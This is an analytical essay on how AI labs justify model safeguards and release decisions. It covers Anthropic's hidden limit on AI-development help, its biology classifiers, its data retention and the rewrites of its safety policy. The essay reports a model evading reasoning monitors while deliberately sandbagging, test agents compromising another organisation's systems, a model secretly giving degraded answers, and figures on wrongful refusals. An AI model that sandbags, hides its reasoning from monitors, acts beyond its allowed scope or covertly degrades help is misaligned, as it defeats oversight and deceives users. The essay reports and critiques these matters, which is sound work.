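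Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, focused on the first of these problems. In a post that Goldman quoted, he complained that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so that "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases". Section 1.5 does not address this complaint. But Anthropic argues in the February report that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices for others to copy, and a reader who accepts that argument might also accept the unequal treatment.

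In the same card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model, did not cross the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. So the case for the limit can't rest on that threshold. The limit may still have been needed, because the threshold covers models that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically accelerate it, and a model could be very useful to a rival long before that.

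The card contains one test that bears on the marginal risk. Anthropic has each model try to speed up the training of a small language model, and divides the original training time by the best time the model achieves. Over roughly 30 trials each, the average speedups were:

| Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 times |
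| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6 times |

On these numbers, a developer who gets Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5 loses about half the speedup. But Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had already released for general use, achieved nearly three-quarters of Mythos 5's speedup. Opus 4.8 also typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, and its strongest attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A developer who prompts it to keep going might therefore lose less than the averages suggest.

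The test is weak evidence about frontier work, where skilled engineers have presumably already made the easy improvements. A reader would still want this sort of evidence alongside the decision, but Anthropic doesn't mention the test in Section 1.5.

The expected effect depends on what blocked developers do next. On FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems that includes some machine learning research, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 came first, ahead of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Losing access to it for such work would therefore set developers back, some more than others. OpenAI and Google can use their own models for research, while a small company or an academic group has to use models that others sell. The limit probably hinders developers who are far behind Anthropic more than those close to it. Small developers may well have weaker safeguards, but they are also less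 likely to build the most dangerous systems soon, so it is hard to say how much the limit reduces risk.

Anthropic claims another benefit about 40 pages after the limit first appears in the card, so it is easy to miss. If rivals have less reason to use Fable 5 for serious AI research, a misaligned Fable 5 would have fewer chances to undermine that research. Anthropic counts the limit, together with the terms of service, as a moderate protection against this risk. This benefit strengthens the case for having some limit.

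The most obvious alternative to the hidden limit was the visible fallback that Anthropic already used for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic switched to it within two days. Another alternative is vetted access. Anthropic was setting up a program to give approved biologists the abilities it withheld from everyone else, but Section 1.5 describes nothing similar for AI developers. Such a program would address the worry about weak safeguards particularly well, because applicants could show what safeguards they have. The main difficulty is that few companies would want a competitor inspecting them.

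Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a more radical proposal from Howard. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," Howard wrote. But other developers, with the best model to help them, might overtake its maker and advance the frontier themselves. The proposal would reduce the concentration of power that worries Howard, but give more help to the developers who worry Anthropic. Choosing between this proposal and Anthropic's limits requires judging which danger is greater, and no test result in the card would settle that.

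Mowshowitz defended Fable 5's restrictions in general by pointing out that users' realistic alternative was to have Opus all the time. This is a strong argument for accepting any restriction Anthropic needed in order to release the model. It is weaker for the AI-development limit, because the model hadn't crossed the relevant threshold and Anthropic could perhaps have released it without that limit.

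The limits first harm people whose requests the classifier flags. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested in a post Goldman quoted that researchers working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic's examples of what it targets have little to do with medicine. Whether Neyshabur was right depends on how often the classifier mistakes ordinary machine learning for frontier development, and the revised passage gives no figure for that. Anthropic may have dropped the 0.03% estimate because it no longer applied to a visible and probably broader limit, but it didn't include a new estimate in the passage.

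Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If he was right, the limit also hurt people who never use Claude, because it made it harder for them to win support for better-justified safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Ball also gave Anthropic credit for correcting the mistake quickly.

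Ball's remark also raises the question of authority. Anthropic can generally decide what it sells, and its customers agree to its terms. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the ban on building competing systems was standard across the industry. But that ban doesn't obviously cover an academic who designs a chip, and agreeing to it is different from agreeing to receive deliberately poor answers.

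Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it gains commercially when its rivals get less help. In the card's section on model welfare, Anthropic calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The safety reason could still be true, but outside evidence is more valuable because readers can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

Anthropic consulted Claude models about the planned safeguards by giving them internal documents and interviewing them. It reports that Mythos 5 raised several concerns, that the company had resolved the central ones by launch, and that the model prefers the visible version. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress, but the launched version did not increase either. Section 1.5 mentions no similar consultation with the researchers whose work the limit would affect. A few conversations with them would probably have revealed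 the objection to secrecy before it was raised publicly.

The seventh question, what would reverse the decision, has no answer in either version of the passage. Anthropic could have written that it would lift the limit once competing models were as capable as Fable 5, since blocked developers could then switch to those models. It could also have promised to exempt companies that met a published safety standard. Public anger ended the secrecy, but it is hard to predict and is a check only on measures that people notice.

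### The limit in later documents

It is unclear what happened to the limit after June. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The summary and introduction of its system card give biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas with extra safeguards but don't mention AI development, and the card has no section on new safeguards like the one in June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again names cybersecurity and biology in its introduction.

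Anthropic may have dropped the limit, or it may have kept it and stopped listing it among the main safeguards because it was no longer new. These passages fit either explanation. If Anthropic had given a condition for lifting the limit, readers would know what evidence to look for.

### What one case can show

The limit on AI-development help is an unusual measure. It attracted attention because Anthropic hid how it worked from the people it affected, and because many of those people write about AI for a living. This case is not enough to conclude that labs explain their other decisions equally badly. The critics are also unrepresentative, since journalists and bloggers tend to quote people with strong opinions.

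But the case does show that a lab can describe a measure's design fairly precisely while saying little about why it chose that measure. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic described the targets, the techniques and the expected share of traffic, but gave no reason for the secrecy, which caused most of the trouble. The description might have been useful to an engineer, but it would mainly have given a customer a reason not to trust the model.

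In the reversal, Anthropic made the limit visible but kept it. This gave the Reddit user the open refusal they would have accepted. Willison still wanted the category removed, and making the limit visible did nothing about the imbalance of power that Howard had complained about. Better engineering could reduce false alarms, but neither Willison nor Howard was asking for a more accurate classifier.

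## What system cards and safeguard announcements argue for

The table below extends the comparison from Anthropic's limits on AI-development help to six other measures from three companies, including some that the companies explained fairly well. The ratings are this reference's reading of each company's published explanations of its decisions. "Yes" means the company gives an answer that a reader could check or dispute, "partly" means it touches on the question, and "no" means it doesn't address the question in those explanations.

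| Measure | Aim | Need | Effect | Alternatives | Costs | Authority | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic adds cyber and biology classifiers to Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days (June 2026) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
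| Anthropic narrows the biology classifier (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with cyber safeguards (September 2026) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Meta releases the Llama 3.1 model for download (July 2024) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |

No second reader has checked these ratings, and another person might easily change a "partly" to a "yes" or a "no". Some findings don't depend on those calls. Every company states an aim, and five of the six explanations would leave out who has the authority to decide even if every "partly" became a "yes". If every "partly" became a "no", none of the explanations would include what would reverse the decision.

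The choice of measures is a bigger weakness. Four of the six come from Anthropic, and all six attracted wide attention. Labs probably explain famous decisions more fully than routine ones, so the table may make the labs look better than they are.

### Holding a model back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. It gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic came closest to giving a reason on page 14, where it wrote that the model's skills could, "if broadly available, also accelerate offensive exploitation". In testing, the model had found and exploited, without human help, *zero-day* flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

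Anthropic states the decision in the abstract, names cybersecurity as the main reason in the introduction, and spends about a page on how it reached the decision. This explanation is short for a card of about 245 pages, which has seven pages on cybersecurity and 91 on whether the model behaves as intended. But a reader who finds the right page learns what Anthropic wanted to prevent and why it thought the danger was new.

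Anthropic adds in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had judged the catastrophic risks to be low, did not require the decision. It therefore couldn't justify the decision by citing a rule, as it had in May 2025 when it activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wasn't sure then that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, and called the step precautionary and provisional.

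Anthropic didn't mention the downsides of withholding Mythos Preview in this explanation. Small software companies and volunteer programmers outside the partner group couldn't use a tool that could have found flaws in their code. Anthropic also didn't compare withholding the model with releasing it behind strong classifiers, the approach it took with a similar model two months later.

Anthropic did give a rough condition for changing course. In the June launch post for Fable 5, it recalled saying in April that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards "were strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and it now judged that they were. Outside bug hunters had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Outsiders can't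 easily judge whether that counts as "reliably", because Anthropic set no standard for it.

### Going ahead with a release

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6 Astra. It released Astra on 3 September 2026, although this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

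The closest thing to a reason appears in the second paragraph of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days earlier. OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its framework. A release can meet this standard even if nobody has compared releasing now with doing another month of safety work.

In another post about Astra, OpenAI did offer a benefit to weigh against the risk, arguing that models with advanced cyber skills should "help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do". OpenAI's own test results make this a better reason for a limited release than for a general one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model finished writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard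 safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders under its Daybreak Blue program.

The system card has more than 50 figures but only one sentence on who decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. According to that sentence, an internal report on the safeguards informed a recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership then made the decision. The other five explanations contain even less about who decided. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), lists the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, and nearly all of them concern how well the model or its protections perform.

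The fifth point would make most readers wonder why OpenAI went ahead. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding things from the programs that monitor its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told each model to get questions about dangerous subjects wrong on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sabotaged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

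OpenAI answers that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in its other tests. OpenAI also found that when Astra secretly worked on hard maths problems, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning always detected this. These findings support release, but a model able to hide poor performance might also be able to hide bad behaviour in the tests meant to reassure people. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card, acknowledging that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

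OpenAI was clearer about why it began an earlier pause in training and what ended it. Agents running a hacking test had compromised another organisation's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its infrastructure more secure. It held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

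Google took a more gradual route with Gemini 4 Argon. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company was giving the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Its headings cover the risks one by one, with seven pages on cyberattacks and eight on safeguards against misuse. No heading up to page 92 mentions the release decision, the benefits of release or the alternatives. The closest is "Trusted Access", on pages 11 and 12.

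The table leaves Google out because headings are weak evidence. A company can give its reasons under any title or in a separate post. Google also published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on its approach to the model's safety. Argon is also no longer Google's strongest model. On 28 October Google introduced a successor, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes as having state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities.

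Meta made its case for Llama 3.1 mostly in an open letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Llama 3.1 is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Zuckerberg argued that people should compare a model's dangers with what a search engine already provides, and that wide access would help large institutions keep small bad actors in check. He also argued that keeping American models closed wouldn't keep them from China, which could steal them. He acknowledged Meta's commercial interest in not depending on a rival's platform.

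Many people disagree with these arguments, but they do concern whether to release the model. The main thing missing is what would lead Meta to reverse its decision. This is especially important for open-weight models because Meta can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so any condition for stopping has to apply before the release.

### Arguing from the alternatives

The June launch post for Fable 5 partly justifies the classifiers. Anthropic argued that the model could give attackers help "they couldn't have received from other sources", such as search engines, which is a claim about marginal risk. It said it was blocking more biology questions than the narrow set about weapons it had blocked before because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific tasks.

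It supported the second reason with a test on the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Without any training for the task, the model was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell's assembly. Anthropic reports a more striking result in the system card. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Six teams is a small sample, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise.

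To support the claim about marginal risk, Anthropic would also have to compare Fable 5 with rival models that an attacker could use, and neither test does that.

Anthropic is candid in the post about the main trade-off. "Our priority was to safely release Fable as soon as we could", it wrote, even if that made the safeguards too broad. This quote is from the biology section, which has one chart of test results. The cybersecurity section has two more. The post gives about as much space to reasons as to results, a very different balance from the system card.

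In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in tests. Most of the post is about why the company had blocked so much before.

Anthropic explained that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users. It said it had rejected the alternative of holding the model back until the safeguards were much better, which would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". It also admitted that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to trigger the classifier.

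Anthropic probably didn't invent this justification after the fact. The post came two months after the decision, but Anthropic had given a shorter version of the same trade-off at launch. The estimate of the delay also looks reasonable. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it would have delayed everyone's access by about two months, assuming the work would have taken equally long without live users.

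The August post is evidence against the claim that labs explain only how well their safeguards work. But it leaves out what evidence would persuade Anthropic to unblock dual-use research for everyone, and who else should have a say in that decision.

Mowshowitz uses the same kind of comparison to defend Fable 5's restrictions, arguing that without Fable 5, users would have had Opus all the time. This is hard to dispute for individual users, because Opus 4.8 remained available and nobody had to choose Fable 5. But the argument would also justify much worse safeguards. A Fable 5 that sent 90% of requests to Opus would still have been better for its users than no Fable 5. Defending the classifiers Anthropic built requires comparing them with narrower ones, or with early access for vetted biologists. Mowshowitz accepted part of this, since he wanted Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate from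 about 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%.

### Who bears the costs

An average can hide how unevenly a safeguard affects different people. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected accounts from independent evaluators, whose tests contain more science and security questions than ordinary use.

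| Where the rate comes from | Share of work refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, sessions with early users | Less than 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, across ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Scores from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, show the same thing. When Vals counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Opus had supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on that test. Biologists were paying for a model that mostly wasn't answering their questions, though programmers might never notice the classifiers.

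The classifiers also made the model harder to evaluate. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. The article points out that testing without the classifiers measures a model the public can't use, while scores obtained with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. People who read the results therefore get weaker independent evidence about how good the model is.

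Anthropic made this worse by requiring 30-day data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions.

Anthropic explained the retention in one paragraph of the launch post and gave no test results. It wrote that the data "will help us defend against complex and novel attacks", including attacks spread over many requests. That is a sensible reason to keep records, because each request in such an attack may look harmless on its own. Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. But it didn't explain why it needed 30 days rather than seven, or whether it could catch these attacks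 without storing customers' text.

Within three months of the June policy, Anthropic introduced a milder alternative. Customers had pushed back, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, and in September Anthropic introduced a new system for businesses with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's claim that the system can protect privacy as well as storing nothing would, while still letting Anthropic police malicious use. The June policy may have been the best option at the time, since the new system presumably took months to build. But if Anthropic had written in June that it was looking for a way to do without the stored data, customers could have treated the policy as temporary.

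OpenAI was fairly open about the drawbacks of Astra's safeguards. It warned in *Path to Astra* that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even work that didn't appear to be about cybersecurity. The system card also includes figures from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. SecureBio found that Astra, with its stricter safeguards, refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

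The card doesn't contain the numbers needed to judge whether that is a good trade. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $1 and 10 requests in a million are harmful. By the formula used earlier for comparing safeguards, Astra's stricter behaviour is better only if each additional harmful request it refuses prevents more than about $22,000 of harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, that threshold is about $221. SecureBio's questions are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the real rate of wrong refusals may be lower.

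### The case for leaving reasons out

Labs have some good reasons to publish less than they know, most obviously that attackers read these documents too. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of a longer internal report containing details that could help attackers. It also withheld the names of products in which Astra had found flaws that might still be unfixed. It did not publish its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, but showed them to selected outsiders.

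This is a strong argument for keeping certain facts secret. A lab could do real harm by explaining exactly which steps towards a weapon its model makes easier, or which attacks its classifier tends to miss, so some answers about need and expected effect have to stay vague. The argument is much weaker for the other questions. For example, Anthropic's admission in August that it had considered delaying Fable 5 probably would not help an attacker.

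Trade secrets are another reason labs don't fully explain their decisions. A release date may depend on how much computing power a company has, what it expects a rival to launch, or how fast it is running out of money, and no company will publish all of that. But these are the motives a sceptical reader most wants to weigh against the stated safety reasons. A lab could admit that commercial timing played a part without giving figures, much as Zuckerberg did for Llama.

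Labs could also reply that a system card is a test report and the wrong place to look for the case for release. Leaving that case out might make the results more trustworthy, because people who have to defend a launch may be tempted to choose tests that make the model look good.

That is a fair reason to put the argument somewhere else, provided that readers can find it. For the cyber and biology classifiers, Anthropic directed readers to the argument with one sentence and a link to the launch post. But a launch post is also an advertisement. In this one, the reasons for the classifiers come after benchmark results, customer feedback and an account of the model finishing a Pokémon game, so readers may trust those reasons less.

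Anthropic used about one page of a 245-page document to explain why it was withholding Mythos Preview. A second page on the decision's downsides and the other options it had considered would have made the document only slightly longer, so length is not a good reason for leaving them out.

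## How company safety policies and risk reports justify going ahead

A system card can reasonably leave out the case for a release if the lab has already made that case elsewhere, most naturally in its frontier safety policy. For example, if the policy already sets out which protections a model needs once it can help people make biological weapons, the card for a new model only has to show that those protections are in place.

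This reply has considerable merit. A lab that writes its rules early doesn't yet know which product the rules will delay, so it has less reason to bend them. Outsiders can also tell more easily when it breaks a rule than when it weighs a case badly. But the reply only moves the question to an earlier document, because the lab still needs to have given good reasons for the rule when it wrote it.

### What an if-then rule settles

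For more than two years, Anthropic built its policy around rules of the form "if a model can do this, we will protect it like that". The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the document, has six steps:

1. Anthropic names a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.
2. It fully tests any model that is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested.
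3. If it can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
4. It puts the required protections in place and gathers evidence that attackers are very unlikely to get past them.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.
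6. If the protections aren't ready, Anthropic uses interim measures that are equally reassuring. Failing that, it replaces the model with a weaker one or even deletes it, and it pauses the training of models at least as capable until its security is good enough.

The third step is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the company. The last two steps cover who decides and what would make Anthropic withdraw a model, which system cards often leave out. But the procedure doesn't include Anthropic's reasons for choosing this threshold and these protections, or for building such models at all.

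Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. It sensibly kept its list of worrying capabilities confidential. It said it had chosen which dangers to prioritise with the help of commissioned research, experts and forecasters, but it did not disclose their conclusions.

The protections were meant to bring risk down to "acceptable levels", but Anthropic gave no figure for how much risk is acceptable. It said it believed the protections were achievable with enough investment and planning. That suggests a company could adopt them, but they could still be too weak.

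A lab that completes the steps in its safety policy "may deploy" the model, but it also needs a reason to do so. Anthropic wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development", but it didn't show how it weighed them.

The rules also cover only the dangers on Anthropic's list. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would keep assessing cyberattack capability but set no threshold for it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the AI governance research group GovAI, note that the February 2026 version dropped cyber operations without explanation. No rule required Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview six weeks later because of its hacking ability, or to limit Fable 5's help with AI development. The defence that a lab settled the matter earlier works fairly well for biological weapons protections, but it fails for these two decisions, which were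 among Anthropic's most discussed of the year.

### The promise to pause

In its early policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary, but the policy always included an exception, which grew over time.

| Version | If protections aren't ready | If rivals are less careful |
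|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Use interim measures, or else withdraw the model and pause training | Anthropic might lower the required protections |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | No general promise to pause | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its strictest standards alone |

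Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept all its existing protections but moved some of the most demanding future ones into the recommendations for the industry. One of these, Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's security scale, would protect a model from theft by state-level attackers.

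Anthropic's main reason for going ahead was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it a bad incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly protections or a pause.

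Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. In Williams and Freund's summary, his reasons are that the existing protections had taken a lot of work, nobody can yet achieve the highest level of security, and sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

Anthropic's own records suggest the worry about incentives is realistic. One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the duty that came with it.

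A suspicious reader would say that Anthropic abolished a rule just before it applied. In Anthropic's defence, it had already done much of what the rule required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

Critics accused Anthropic of making its promise look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it, although they were less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause was likely. The critics are also right that Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals didn't, "has not yet arisen".

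Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and either actually paused or used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, say so openly and publish more about its reasoning. They prefer the last option, because a company shouldn't keep commitments it won't follow.

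That seems reasonable, but Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release wouldn't cause the same alarm.

### Redefining the threshold for novel weapons

The rules have also changed in less obvious ways. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could help capable teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. It has defined this threshold in three ways since March 2025:

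- In versions 2.1 and 2.2, a model crossed it by substantially improving the weapons development of a moderately resourced state program.
- In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping attackers, such as expert-backed teams, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.
- Since version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, a model crosses it by standing in for scarce human expertise. A well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

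The May definition requires more help from the model but also covers less destructive weapons. If a model lets an expert team finish a devastating weapon in half the time, but the team still needs its star virologist, the model probably crosses the February threshold but not the May one. A model that replaces the virologist, but for a weapon only about as bad as COVID-19, crosses the May threshold, which covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" the pandemic's, but not the February one.

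Anthropic said it changed the definition to "better track the threat model of concern". The new definition may do that, since a shortage of experts is a plausible obstacle to making new weapons. But Anthropic made the change two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and explained it in one line of the changelog. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new definition a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

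The redefinition probably made little difference to Fable 5's protections. Anthropic has committed to applying its existing type of safeguards to a wider range of uses if a model crosses the threshold. It did roughly that in June, when it blocked nearly all biology questions. The stricter standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably, is a recommendation for the industry.

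Mowshowitz objects more generally to such changes. He would like labs to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for". But he accepts that a lab must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to make strict ones. So an earlier rule is a good justification for going ahead only if the lab left it alone or gave good reasons for rewriting it.

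### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's risk reports address why it builds these models, a question its if-then rules left open. Under the current policy, each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, although the EU's code of practice and California law call for broadly similar information.

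In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage, automated research and two kinds of weapons as "very low" or "low". In one short paragraph near the end, it wrote that it believed its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the work kept the company in a position to do good.

Anthropic described three ways it could do good as a leading developer. It could put extra effort into especially beneficial uses, such as medicine and education. It could find ways to make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy. And it could tell governments and the public what AI can do, with the credibility that comes from building it.

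These are sensible things to count, and Anthropic tried to include only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. But it didn't estimate how large those benefits were. Its most specific figures were discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists using its research connectors over 28 days. These figures show that people used the programs, but not how much the programs helped them.

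The risks are also hard to compare with others, because a "low" risk can be a small probability of an enormous loss. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report put the chance of a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon at no more than about 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year. Anthropic also wrote that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars a year in expected damage. By that estimate, a 0.2% annual chance would mean at least tens of billions of dollars a year.

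This figure is from the top of Anthropic's range, and it appears to cover the whole danger, not just what Claude adds. But if Claude increased the danger by a tenth, it would still add billions of dollars a year in expected damage. The benefits might easily be larger, but to show that, Anthropic would have to measure them on a similar scale.

A bigger problem for the verdict is that Anthropic doesn't know whether faster AI development increases or reduces risk overall. It called acceleration a "meaningful" caveat to its finding that the risks were low. Anthropic's benefits also depend on staying at the frontier, which speeds up other companies. If the effect of acceleration is harmful and large, it could outweigh everything else in the calculation, so the cost-benefit test can't be very convincing.

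Anthropic compared its strategy with only one alternative, ceasing to be a frontier company. It wrote that this would mean losing a "hard-to-replicate opportunity" to help the public. It didn't consider staying six months behind the leader, for example, or using its best models only for safety research. A reader would want to know whether either option could preserve much of the benefit while speeding up rivals less, or would be commercially impossible.

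Anthropic warned that its argument would have to rely more on this part if the risks increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had no plan to release Model 2, a stronger internal model, but it wasn't slowing development in general. The company's August report also disclosed that some contractors' conversations had gone without the biological filters for eleven months, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

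The August report is 186 pages long, and its argument about misalignment alone has eight numbered claims. Mowshowitz describes the section on benefits as a list of good deeds. The list includes how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview, supported some safety legislation, refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and published its own failures. Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test.

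The section on acceleration had improved, though. According to Mowshowitz, it now covered rivals using Claude to advance their own AI development. Anthropic had the same concern when it limited such help in Fable 5 in June.

Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the benefits but doubts that Anthropic can judge them objectively. The company has a great deal of money at stake. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that its stock market launch on 19 November raised more than $81 billion. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a public statement about the company's risk-taking, which the Center for AI Safety released the day before the launch. The Center also publishes the newsletter in which Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote.

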